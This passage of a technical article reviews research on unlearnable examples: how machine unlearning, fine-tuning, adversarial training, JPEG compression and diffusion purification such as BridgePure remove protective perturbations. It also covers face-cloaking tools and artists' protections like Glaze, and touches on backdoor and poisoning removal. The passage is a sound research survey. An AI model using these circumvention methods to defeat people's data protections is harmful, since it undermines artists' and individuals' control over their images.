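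None of this limits a later repair, because the theorem applies to the images in the training set and not to the network's weights. When a trainer fine-tunes on clean images alone, the protected images are no longer in the training set, and protecting them didn't change the Bayes error of the clean ones. Suppose the owner had replaced every photograph with static, which would give a Bayes error of 90% for ten equally common classes. A network trained on the static couldn't recognize ships, but the theorem doesn't rule out training it to do so afterwards on clean photographs.

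The protected images might still leave the weights in a state that clean data can't fully repair. Zhang and colleagues don't test this, but they could take their network that scored 69.68%, fine-tune it on the clean half of its training set with no limit on how far the weights move, and see whether it reaches 91.16%.

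## Can machine unlearning remove the perturbations' effect from the weights?

If every training image was protected, perfect machine unlearning would leave the trainer with an untrained network, because there would be no other data to learn from. Unlearning can give the trainer an accurate network only if the training set also contained plenty of clean images.

Even then, accuracy may fall. When Huang and colleagues trained on mixtures of clean and protected data, the protected images improved accuracy slightly, and perfect deletion would also remove that gain.

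The trainer therefore wants unlearning to remove the shortcut and improve accuracy. The data owner may want the trainer to remove everything the network learned from the protected images, including any knowledge of the clean originals that leaked through the perturbation. In *SoK*, Zhang and colleagues measured both outcomes.

### Three ways to delete data without retraining

Retraining from scratch is slow for large models, so Zhang and colleagues compared it with three approximations. None of the three has the kind of guarantee that the researchers' theorems on certified unlearning assume.

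Influence functions estimate in one step where the weights would have ended up without the deleted data $D_f$:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta + \alpha\,H^{-1}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\hat\theta; D_f)$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and $\alpha$ scales the step. For ResNet-18, $H$ would have more than $10^{14}$ entries, so the experiments used an approximation built from gradients. (The paper prints a minus sign in place of the plus, which would make the network fit the deleted data better. The measured drops in accuracy suggest that the experiments used the right sign.)

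Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the deleted images, here for five epochs. Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on only the retained images, here for ten epochs, in the hope that the network loses whatever those images don't reinforce. If the retained images are all clean, fine-tuning is the recovery attack without its limit on distance.

Zhang and colleagues applied each method at a gentle and a strong setting to ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The perturbations were sample-wise error-minimising noise, Transferable Unlearnable Examples (TUE), PUE and the one-pixel method OPS.

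### Deleting the protected part of a class

In the subset-level experiments, 90% of the images in each class were protected and 10% were clean. Zhang and colleagues then deleted either the protected or the clean images from one class at a time. The next table shows the results of deleting the protected cars from a network trained on PUE.

| Method | Protected cars (deleted) | Clean originals of those cars | Clean cars kept in training | Test images, all classes |
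|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 100% | 92.72% | 100% | 82.76% |
| Retraining | 3.75% | 88.47% | 100% | 81.49% |
| Influence functions, gentle | 100% | 90.40% | 100% | 82.67% |
| Influence functions, strong | 26.96% | 44.49% | 48.22% | 71.28% |
| Gradient ascent, gentle | 100% | 90.96% | 100% | 82.71% |
| Gradient ascent, strong | 95.70% | 66.62% | 84.89% | 80.33% |
| Fine-tuning, gentle | 100% | 92.27% | 100% | 82.67% |
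| Fine-tuning, strong | 3.04% | 88.59% | 92.00% | 63.58% |

*Accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, from Zhang and colleagues.*

The gentle settings left the shortcut intact. Strong fine-tuning nearly matched retraining in the first two columns, but it lowered test accuracy by 18 points. The trade-off was the same for the other classes and perturbations.

The clean originals were easier to forget. With suitable settings, influence functions and gradient ascent lowered accuracy on them while keeping the network accurate elsewhere. But there was little leaked information to remove. Averaged over the eight classes tested, retraining without the protected images lowered accuracy on their clean originals by only 3.6 to 4.4 points, depending on the perturbation. Even these drops may overstate the leak, because the retrained network saw only a tenth as many car images as images of any other class, which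 would make it less likely to predict "car".

The retrained network recognised 88% of the cars without their perturbation but only 4% with it, although it had never trained on the car perturbation. This is probably because most images in the other nine classes still carried perturbations, so the network had learned to assign perturbed images to one of those classes. A low score in the first column therefore doesn't show that a network has stopped responding to perturbations. A network free of all the shortcuts would label most of the protected cars correctly.

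These experiments also started from networks that worked fairly well, with test accuracies of 75% to 83%, because a tenth of their training data was clean. The relevant test for someone with a broken classifier would be to unlearn the protected images of all ten classes at once and compare the result with a network trained only on the clean tenth.

### When fine-tuning strengthens the leaked knowledge

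Fine-tuning with poorly chosen settings sometimes improved recognition of the images it was supposed to delete. With TUE, the network recognised 84.10% of the clean originals of the protected aeroplanes before deletion. Gentle fine-tuning raised this to 86.91%, while retraining lowered it to 78.84%. After gentle fine-tuning, the network still labelled every protected aeroplane correctly, so the shortcut remained too.

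Zhang and colleagues describe this as reinforcing leaked knowledge, but it could also be new learning. The retained data included clean aeroplanes but no protected ones, so the network could no longer use the aeroplane shortcut to lower its loss, and training would push it more towards learning from the pictures themselves. Fine-tuning the retrained network on the same retained images would help distinguish the two explanations. If its accuracy on the originals rose just as much, those images would be enough to explain the gain.

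Strong fine-tuning gave a more extreme result for cats protected with TUE. Accuracy on the protected cats fell to 2.27%, while accuracy on their clean originals rose from 67.73% to 76.42%. Test accuracy over all classes fell from 81.59% to 67.14%. Some of the gain on clean cats may come from the network predicting "cat" too often, and accuracy on cats alone can't distinguish this from a repair.

### Deleting a whole class

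In the class-level experiments, all the images of aeroplanes, cars, birds and cats were protected, and the other six classes were clean. Zhang and colleagues deleted one class at a time and used the ship and truck classes to check for damage.

Fine-tuning did much better here. At the strong setting, it brought accuracy on the deleted images below 2% and kept accuracy on ships and trucks above 90% in 13 of the 16 cases (four perturbations for each of four protected classes). Influence functions did so in seven cases and gradient ascent in three.

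The task suits fine-tuning because the retained data contain no images of the deleted class, so every batch lowers the network's score for that label. In the subset-level experiments, the retained set still included clean cars, so fine-tuning continued to train the network to predict "car".

Gradient ascent often either left the deleted images at nearly 100% or wrecked the whole network. The toy network with the ship and horse speckles suggests why. At log-odds of 9.6, an image's push on the weights is about 0.00007, so gradient ascent barely moves at first. When the log-odds reach zero, the push is 0.5, about 7,000 times stronger. A step size large enough to start the ascent can easily be far too large later.

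Successfully deleting a protected class doesn't restore the network's ability to recognise it. The network trained on error-minimising noise recognised 5.3% of clean test birds before deletion and none afterwards. This may satisfy a data owner, but not a trainer who wants the network to recognise birds.

### What membership inference can detect

Accuracy can miss traces of the deleted data, so researchers also use membership inference, which predicts whether a given image was in a network's training set. The simplest version classifies an image as a training image if the network's loss on it is below a set threshold, because networks usually have a lower loss on images they were trained on.

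Zhang and colleagues applied three versions of a membership inference test to the clean originals of the protected images. One uses whether the network's label is correct, one uses the probabilities it assigns, and one uses the entropy of its prediction. None of the three unlearning methods consistently lowered the tests' success rate to that of a retrained network, and fine-tuning and influence functions often raised it. After strong influence-function deletion of cats protected with PUE, the network labelled none of the clean cats correctly, yet the probability-based test classified 85% of them as members. That share was 70% before deletion and 71% after retraining. The two results are compatible because a network can assign a high probability to a wrong label.

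Zhang and colleagues conclude that unlearning may make the clean originals more exposed. Their baseline makes this hard to judge, because the test called 71% of the clean cat images members even though the retrained network had never trained on any cat image, protected or clean. In 13 of the 16 class-level cases, the probability-based rate was already lower before deletion than after retraining, so a trainer who had deleted nothing would have met the standard of matching the retrained network. Reporting how often the test flags other clean cat images that nobody used in any form would show how many of these detections are false alarms.

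The problem also occurs with unprotected data. In *MUBox*, a comparison of 23 unlearning methods, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) retrained a network without 1,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images. The new network had never trained on those images, but five membership tests classified only 10% to 31% of them as unseen.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, built a more sensitive test. They added random Gaussian noise $\xi$, with standard deviation $\epsilon_p$, to 1.5% of the training images and kept a record of it. After unlearning, they computed the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the pixels of each original image and measured how well it lined up with the noise:

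$$I = \frac{\langle g,\xi\rangle}{\epsilon_p\,\|g\|_2}$$

If the network holds no trace of the noise, $I$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An average above zero indicates a trace. Most of the eight unlearning methods tested looked successful under ordinary membership inference, but this test showed that none had fully removed the noisy images' effect.

A data owner could adapt this test by adding a little random noise on top of the protective perturbation and keeping a record of it. The perturbation would suit the test less well because it isn't random, and a network might respond to it for other reasons. The owner would also need access to the network's gradients, which a trainer is unlikely to give voluntarily.

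### Bringing a deleted class back

Zhang and colleagues ran the recovery attack on the networks from which they had deleted a class, using a tenth of that class's clean training images. For protected classes deleted with influence functions or gradient ascent, the attack restored accuracy on the class to close to that of a network trained on clean data. For those deleted with fine-tuning, accuracy after the attack stayed close to that of the retrained network at a radius of 0.4 and fell below it at 0.8.

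They suggest that the "negative" updates of influence functions and gradient ascent are easy to reverse with "positive" training on the deleted class, while fine-tuning takes more steps on more data and makes the features of the other classes more stable. A simpler explanation may be that fine-tuning moved the weights too far for an attack limited to a distance of 0.4 or 0.8 to move them back. For error-minimising noise, the strong fine-tuning setting used a step size of 0.03, over a thousand times that of gradient ascent, and ran for twice as many epochs on a much larger set of images, so it probably moved the weights much further. The distance also depends on the size of the gradients, so the step size alone doesn't settle the question. Either measuring how far each method moved the weights or running the attack with no limit would settle it.

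The recovered accuracy needs checking because all the images used in the attack had the same label. A network can score 100% on aeroplanes by calling every image an aeroplane, and a small change to its weights is enough to make it do this. Suppose the 512 features that reach the last layer average 0.5. The feature vector then has a length of at least 11, and moving the aeroplane weights by 0.4 in the direction of the average features raises a typical image's aeroplane score by about 4.5. Accuracy on the other nine classes after the attack would show how much of the recovery comes from calling everything an aeroplane. The retrained network is a partial control, since it had the same opportunity to learn to give every image that label.

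Protected classes were mostly harder to recover than clean ones at a radius of 0.8, which Zhang and colleagues take as a reason to combine protection with unlearning. The result fits the class-level accuracies, since a network that never learned to recognise clean birds has less to recover than one that recognised 93% of clean deer.

### A language model trained on protected text

RegText protects text by adding patterns that act as shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B for ten epochs on a collection of sentiment and toxicity tasks protected with RegText. They then tried to make the model unlearn three of the tasks using fine-tuning, gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation (NPO). Gradient ascent tends to wreck the model, and NPO is a variant designed to avoid this.

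| Task | Trained on clean text | Trained on RegText | Retrained without the task | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.20% | 78.80% | 69.30% | 75.60% (fine-tuning) |
| 2 | 99.20% | 87.60% | 88.00% | 91.20% (NPO) |
| 3 | 93.89% | 76.08% | 66.07% | 79.58% to 80.68% (all three methods) |

*Accuracy of Mistral-7B on each task, from Zhang and colleagues.*

The protection was weak even before unlearning. On tasks 1 and 3, the model trained on the protected text scored about ten points higher than the model retrained without the task, so it had learned something from the protected text. That gain is roughly half of the gap between retraining without the task and training on clean text for task 1, and a little over a third for task 3. On task 2, training on the protected text did not improve the score.

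All three unlearning methods raised accuracy on tasks 2 and 3, which Zhang and colleagues call a "more memorized" effect. This is a failure for a data owner who wanted the model to perform worse on the task. But accuracy could have risen without the model memorizing more of the protected text. RegText had lowered accuracy, so weakening the shortcut could raise it, as could further training on related tasks. Testing the unlearned models on text that pairs RegText patterns with the wrong answers would show whether they still relied on the patterns.

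Unlearning initially seemed to work only on Task 1. The recovery curves show that a modest change to the weights restored the lost accuracy.

### Why a hidden trigger is easier to remove

Researchers have more experience of removing other kinds of poison from trained networks, including backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, that makes an otherwise normal classifier give a chosen answer. In *MUBox*, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei added a 4 × 4 patch to 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and relabelled them all as aeroplanes. Most of the unlearning methods they compared stopped the patch from working and kept accuracy on clean images high. Five methods failed, one of which made the network classify almost every image as an aeroplane.

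The same methods were less reliable when the poison was swapped labels, such as aeroplanes labelled as trucks and trucks as aeroplanes. Several restored accuracy on the affected classes but still gave the poisoned training images their false labels. One of these maintained test accuracy with 2,500 swapped labels but not with 5,000.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested a type of poison closer in purpose to unlearnable examples, because it lowers accuracy on all test images. When 1,250 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images were poisoned, accuracy was 69.62%. Ten epochs of further training on the remaining images raised it to 86.69%, compared with 89.24% for retraining. Gradient ascent reduced the network to guessing. Further training was much less effective against poisons that make the network misclassify a few chosen test images, though overall accuracy stayed high.

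They propose two reasons for such failures. Poisoned images move the weights further than ordinary images do, so a method with a tenth of the original computing budget may not fully reverse the change. The poison may also move the weights in directions at right angles to the gradients of clean images, so that training on clean images can't undo it. Experiments with simple linear models supported both ideas. The second also applies to the toy speckle detector, since training on clean ships and horses produces almost no gradient that would remove it.

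In all these cases, the network had plenty of clean images to learn from. A backdoored version of the toy network would have a detector for hulls and legs as well as one for the patch, so it could still tell ships from horses after the patch detector was removed. A network trained entirely on speckled images has only the speckle detector, and removing that would reduce its accuracy to chance. Further training worked for Pawelczyk and colleagues because 48,750 clean images remained. A trainer whose whole dataset is protected has to find clean images elsewhere or start from a network that already has useful features.

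With backdoors, the poison is harder to find. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, point out that if someone identifies only part of the poison, retraining on the remaining data teaches the network the trigger again. Li, Li and colleagues, in *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons*, found that even advanced influence functions could not reliably link a poisoned prediction to the training images that caused it.

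Failing to find some of the protected images usually matters less if the trainer has enough clean ones. The exception is perturbations that damage datasets that mix clean and protected images, such as those designed to raise the Bayes error. The trainer would need to find most of the images with these perturbations before retraining could help.

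## How does weight repair compare with the other ways round the protection?

Weight repair needs some clean images and a network that the protection has already damaged. A trainer who suspects protection can often avoid the damage by choosing a different network, changing the training procedure or cleaning the images before training. Most of these methods need no clean images.

### Training a different network

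In *SoK*, Zhang and colleagues trained two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121) and a transformer (ViT-Tiny) on each of their six perturbations, with ordinary augmentation.

| Perturbation | CIFAR-10: ResNet | DenseNet | ViT | CIFAR-100: ResNet | DenseNet | ViT | ImageNet: ResNet | DenseNet | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 13 | 17 | 23 | 4 | 5 | 13 | 47 | 47 | 30 |
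| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 21 | 18 | 25 | 9 | 9 | 20 | 18 | 21 | 19 |
| Error-maximising, targeted | 9 | 10 | 35 | 7 | 7 | 20 | 6 | 7 | 18 |
| One-Pixel Shortcut (OPS) | 33 | 33 | 23 | 14 | 15 | 29 | 57 | 59 | 30 |
| Transferable Unlearnable Examples | 10 | 10 | 35 | 1 | 1 | 32 | 56 | 60 | 31 |
| PUE | 10 | 10 | about 75 | 3 | 2 | 24 | 15 | 17 | 17 |
| None (clean images) | 95 | 95 | 78 | 71 | 74 | 46 | 63 | 67 | 38 |

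*Clean test accuracy in per cent, rounded, from Zhang and colleagues. The ImageNet tests used a hundred classes.*

Switching from ResNet-18 to DenseNet-121 changed accuracy by less than four points in every case. ViT-Tiny learned more from most of the protected CIFAR data. With Transferable Unlearnable Examples on CIFAR-100, it reached 32% while ResNet-18 stayed at chance. But ViT-Tiny scores only 46% even when trained on clean CIFAR-100, so a trainer who switches to it gives up a lot of accuracy to get round the protection. On ImageNet, ViT-Tiny did worse than the convolutional networks wherever the protection was weak.

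The exception is PUE on CIFAR-10, where ViT-Tiny, with no clean images and no repair, did slightly better than a ResNet-18 did after a recovery attack with 10,000 clean images.

However, Cai and colleagues trained a vision transformer on PUE made with a ResNet-18 surrogate, and it scored only 20.07%. Augmentation could explain much of the difference, because Zhang and colleagues found that it helps ViT-Tiny keep high clean accuracy on protected data. Training both transformers on the same protected files, with and without crops and flips, would show whether it does.

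### Changing the training recipe

Stronger augmentation costs the trainer almost nothing. CutMix, for example, pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and divides the label between the two classes in proportion to their areas. Adversarial training takes more computing. Before each update to the weights, the trainer looks for the small change $r$ to each image that most increases the network's loss, and then trains on the changed image:

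$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|r\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta+r),\,y)\Big]$$

In the toy example with ships and horses, the speckle adds about 96 to the detector's sum. If $\epsilon$ is 8/255, the trainer's change can subtract the whole speckle and bring that contribution to zero. The change can't erase a hull, so the network has to learn to recognize hulls. Finding the change takes several extra gradient calculations per batch, and with ten, training takes roughly eleven times as much computing.

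| Perturbation | Ordinary training | CutMix | Adversarial training | D-VAE purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 94.66% | 95.50% | 84.99% | 93.29% |
| Error-minimising | 10.16% | 26.19% | 84.80% | 91.42% |
| Linearly separable patterns | 13.54% | 20.89% | 84.59% | 91.20% |
| Autoregressive | 11.75% | 18.02% | 83.17% | 91.77% |
| One-Pixel Shortcut (OPS) | 15.56% | 76.40% | 11.08% | 88.95% |
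| FUSE | 9.41% | 13.09% | 10.80% | 12.23% |

*Clean CIFAR-10 accuracy, as reported by Cai and colleagues. Some figures for older perturbations match ones that other groups had already published, so the columns may combine different set-ups.*

Adversarial training removes almost all the protection from error-minimising noise, but it lowers accuracy by about ten points even on clean data. It fails against OPS, which changes a single pixel by far more than the perturbation budget used in training can cancel. CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another, works well against OPS because the pixel that marks a horse can then appear in an image that is mostly ship. It works less well against error-minimising noise, which covers the whole image, so much of the noise remains outside the pasted rectangle.

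A trainer who doesn't know which perturbation the owner used can try both methods and keep the better network. A couple of hundred clean labelled images would be enough to tell 11% accuracy from 76%. Clean test images are useful even to a trainer who never repairs any weights, because a poisoned network scores very well on other protected images.

FUSE, a perturbation developed by Cai and colleagues, resisted all three methods. Cai and colleagues train a generator to make the perturbation while deleting a random band of spatial frequencies at each step, so the remaining frequencies have to protect the image by themselves. The countermeasures in these tests all predate FUSE, though, and a trainer could now design one against it.

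### Cleaning the images

JPEG compression describes each 8 × 8 block of an image as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, then rounds the strength of each pattern, usually most heavily for the fine ones. At low quality settings, this rounding removes many small changes. Cai and colleagues combined JPEG with a filter that removes high frequencies. At quality 10, networks trained on images with error-minimising noise reached 81.93% accuracy, almost the same as the 82.24% from clean images treated the same way. At quality 90, they reached only 25.48%. Even with FUSE, networks reached 54.56% at quality 10. Heavy compression works, but it lowers accuracy by about 12 points compared with ordinary training on clean images.

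D-VAE purifies images with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. The method needs only the protected images. It restored accuracy to 89–92% for the four older perturbations in the table.

A trainer can also purify images with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. The trainer adds enough noise to an image to drown out the perturbation, then has the model remove all the noise. Adding more noise removes more of the protection but also more of the detail. DiffPure, the standard method of this type, needs a diffusion model already trained on a large collection of images.

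Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *BridgePure*, replaced the large collection with a small leak. They assume that the trainer has a few clean images similar to the protected ones and can run the owner's protection tool. The attack has four steps:

1. Run the tool on the clean images to get matching pairs, each with a clean and a protected version.
2. Add some random noise to the protected versions, which helps to prevent overfitting when there are few pairs.
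3. Train a diffusion bridge model on the pairs. An ordinary diffusion model starts from pure noise, but a bridge model starts from a particular protected image and learns the path back to its clean version.
4. Purify the rest of the protected dataset with this model, and train a classifier on the result.

With 100 pairs, the method restored accuracy to 93% on CIFAR-10 images protected by linearly separable patterns, compared with 94% for clean data. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 50% with 100 pairs and 69% with 200.

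This is much stronger evidence than the recovery attack provides that knowledge was extracted from the protected images. A hundred clean CIFAR-10 images, about ten per class, could not alone train a network to anywhere near 93% accuracy, so most of the accuracy must have come from the protected images.

The method depends on access to the protection tool. Public tools such as Glaze, which protects artworks, don't check who owns an image, so anyone can make pairs of original and protected images. A data owner who generates perturbations privately and never releases the program would be harder to attack this way.

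### What each route requires

Fine-tuning a pretrained model also avoids most of the damage in many cases. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned the last part of CLIP, a large model trained on images and their captions, on protected CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose from 79.21% before fine-tuning to 90.19% with error-minimising noise, compared with 90.52% with clean images. With FUSE, which had resisted every recipe in the table above, accuracy still rose to 86.24%, which is most of the gain from clean images.

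| Route | Clean images used | Other requirements | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight repair | 10,000 | A poisoned network | 78.55% (error-minimising) |
| CutMix | None | None | 76.40% (OPS) |
| JPEG and low-pass filter | None | None | 81.93% (error-minimising) |
| Adversarial training | None | Several times more computing | 84.80% (error-minimising) |
| D-VAE | None | Training a purifier | 91.42% (error-minimising) |
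| Fine-tuning CLIP | None | A large pretrained model | 90.19% (error-minimising) |
| BridgePure | 100 | The protection tool; training a purifier | 93% (linearly separable) |

*Results from Wang and colleagues for weight repair, Wang, Lu and colleagues for BridgePure and Cai and colleagues for the rest. The set-ups differ, so small gaps mean little.*

In this comparison, weight repair used the largest number of clean images and gave one of the lowest scores, though a limit on how far the weights could move may have lowered its score. A trainer who still has the protected images would usually get better results by purifying them and training again.

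Repair makes more sense for someone who has the trained network but not its training data, such as a company that downloaded or bought the model. It also takes less computation than retraining on the full dataset.

### Who has clean images?

Clean copies often exist from before the owner started protecting the data. Wang, Lu and colleagues also mention photographs other people took at a party and pictures visitors took of paintings in a gallery. The owner can't perturb any of these.

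A company might instead license part of a collection, scrape the rest in protected form, and use the licensed part as the clean images for a repair. If it only wants to recognise broad categories, such as ships and horses, it could also use clean images from anywhere. It then needs the protected images less, and the repair threatens their owner less. For one person's face or one artist's style, general photographs can't replace the missing images. Those owners have more to lose from a leak, even one of only a few clean images.

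Wang and colleagues imagined a federated-learning participant who uploads slightly repaired weights, but nobody appears to have tested this. All the published recovery attacks on unlearnable examples repaired a single, standalone network.

Even if a repair passes the server's filter for unusual weights, averaging shrinks its effect. If the server averages the uploads of 100 participants equally, a repair of length 1 by one of them moves the shared weights by only 0.01. The participant could also train the shared model on their clean images and upload the result instead. A useful test would compare how much each upload improves the shared model with the server's filter running.

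### Published data can't be protected again

An owner can't revise a perturbation after publishing, so a trainer can keep the files and wait for a better method. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) tested how much this matters for two tools, Fawkes and LowKey. People use these tools to perturb the photographs they post, so that a face-recognition system fails to match them to new, unperturbed photographs.

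The experiments used more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. The system used a pretrained feature extractor and identified each new photograph by matching it to the stored photograph with the closest features. In each of 20 runs, a different person perturbed all their posted photographs. With an older extractor, the system misidentified protected people in 55–77% of their new photographs, compared with 8% for people without protection.

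A trainer could defeat Fawkes and LowKey by waiting for a newer extractor. Fawkes failed against MagFace, an extractor released in March 2021, eight months after the first version of Fawkes. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against an extractor built on CLIP. In these tests, replacing the extractor made the old photographs usable without any weight repair.

Updating Fawkes did not help people who had already posted photographs protected by an older version. Fawkes 1.0 caused a 100% error rate against one extractor when a person used it on every photograph, but the rate fell to 6% when half the photographs had the older version's perturbation instead. Posting a single unprotected photograph also greatly weakened the protection. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that a trainer could use photographs posted before any of these tools existed.

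A trainer who doesn't want to wait could run the tools on public photographs of other people, then fine-tune an extractor to recognise both the original and altered versions. After this, the protected people were no harder to identify than anyone else. A tool that gave each user a different, secret perturbation might block this attack, but Radiya-Dixit and colleagues say nobody knows how to design one, and that it would still be vulnerable to a trainer who waits.

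Someone who published photographs made unlearnable with error-minimising noise in 2021 likewise can't replace every copy with one that uses FUSE. How much that matters depends on how long the data stay valuable. A face recognition system can often match a person at 30 to photographs taken at 20, so protection for faces would have to last for many years. A few months of protection may be enough for images that soon lose their commercial value.

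### Artists and image generators

Artists face a similar problem with text-to-image models, which people can fine-tune on a few pictures to copy a style. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested three protection tools. Glaze and Mist perturb an artwork so that the generator's encoder represents it as if it had a different style. Anti-DreamBooth disrupts fine-tuning by making it harder for the generator to predict the noise it should remove.

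The researchers used work by five historical and five contemporary artists. For each artist, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open image generator, on 18 protected pictures and generated images from ten prompts. They repeated this using four methods of weakening the protection. The most successful, Noisy Upscaling, adds random noise to a protected picture and then runs it through a public upscaling model that can already remove such noise. None of this requires an unprotected copy of the artist's work.

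Five online workers compared each imitation made from protected art with an image from a model fine-tuned on the unprotected originals, judging quality and style separately. If they couldn't tell which was better, they would prefer the imitation from protected art 50% of the time. With Noisy Upscaling, the median preference rate was above 40% for every tool. The method worked about equally well for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%), so the generator's earlier knowledge of famous painters doesn't explain the result.

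Glaze was weak even when nobody tried to remove its protection. With a standard fine-tuning script, workers preferred 30% of the imitations made from Glaze-protected art to those made from the originals. Its developers' evaluation implied a figure of at most 10%. The difference probably comes from small changes in the fine-tuning set-up, which an artist can't control.

The study had only ten artists, and most of its judges were not artists, because many of the artists the researchers approached were reluctant to take part. Online workers may miss differences that matter to a painter, although they may be more like the people who would buy an imitation. After the researchers shared their results, Glaze's developers released version 2.1 to resist these attacks. The update could help protect new pictures, but not the ones artists had already posted.

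Later work shows that the tools protect some pictures better than others. In *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) applied six methods at nine strengths to 300 artworks. They counted a picture as protected if roughly half of the imitations lost its style or became too distorted to use. When they capped the average visibility of the perturbations and used one method and strength for every picture, 17.8% of the pictures fell below this standard on one measure of style, as did 48.4% of the quarter that were hardest to protect.

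Their system, PATINA, makes one short trial perturbation, predicts how well each method and strength would work, and picks the weakest setting likely to be enough. It reduced the failures to 3.8% overall and 3.0% among the hardest quarter. But when the imitator used strong purification, many of the pictures could not be protected at any setting. PATINA can then at least warn the artist before such a picture goes online.

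Some newer perturbations hold up better. *BlurGuard* (2025) tested protections meant to stop AI image editing, using whichever of seven cleaning methods worked best on each picture. All the earlier protections failed, while BlurGuard's own kept working. As with FUSE, the important test will be how well it withstands attacks designed by people who know how it works.

### Is protection worth using if someone can break it?

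Data owners can reply that protection doesn't have to be unbreakable, because making misuse harder may put some people off. Salman and colleagues make this argument in the title of their 2023 paper, *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*. A company that scrapes millions of pictures may prefer to detect and discard the few protected ones rather than purify them, which would give many owners what they wanted. Detection seems feasible. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a detector that found 99.8% of photographs perturbed by Fawkes or LowKey, and 99.8% of the photographs it flagged had been perturbed.

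Having perturbed data discarded helps less when the data are photographs of faces, because a company can still use any unperturbed photographs of the same person. Detecting the perturbations could also draw attention to people who are trying to avoid recognition.

The argument is weaker when someone wants to copy a single artist. That person has only a few pictures to clean, and a public upscaling model does most of the cleaning. The extra work then takes perhaps an afternoon, and less once somebody shares a script.

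Protection also has drawbacks for owners. It takes computing time and can visibly degrade a picture. The larger danger is that people will publish things they would otherwise have kept private, as both Radiya-Dixit and colleagues and Hönig and colleagues warn. A perturbation that stops only careless copying may still be worth a slight loss of quality for an artist who has to post work online to find customers, but an artist who would otherwise have kept a picture offline is safer leaving it there.
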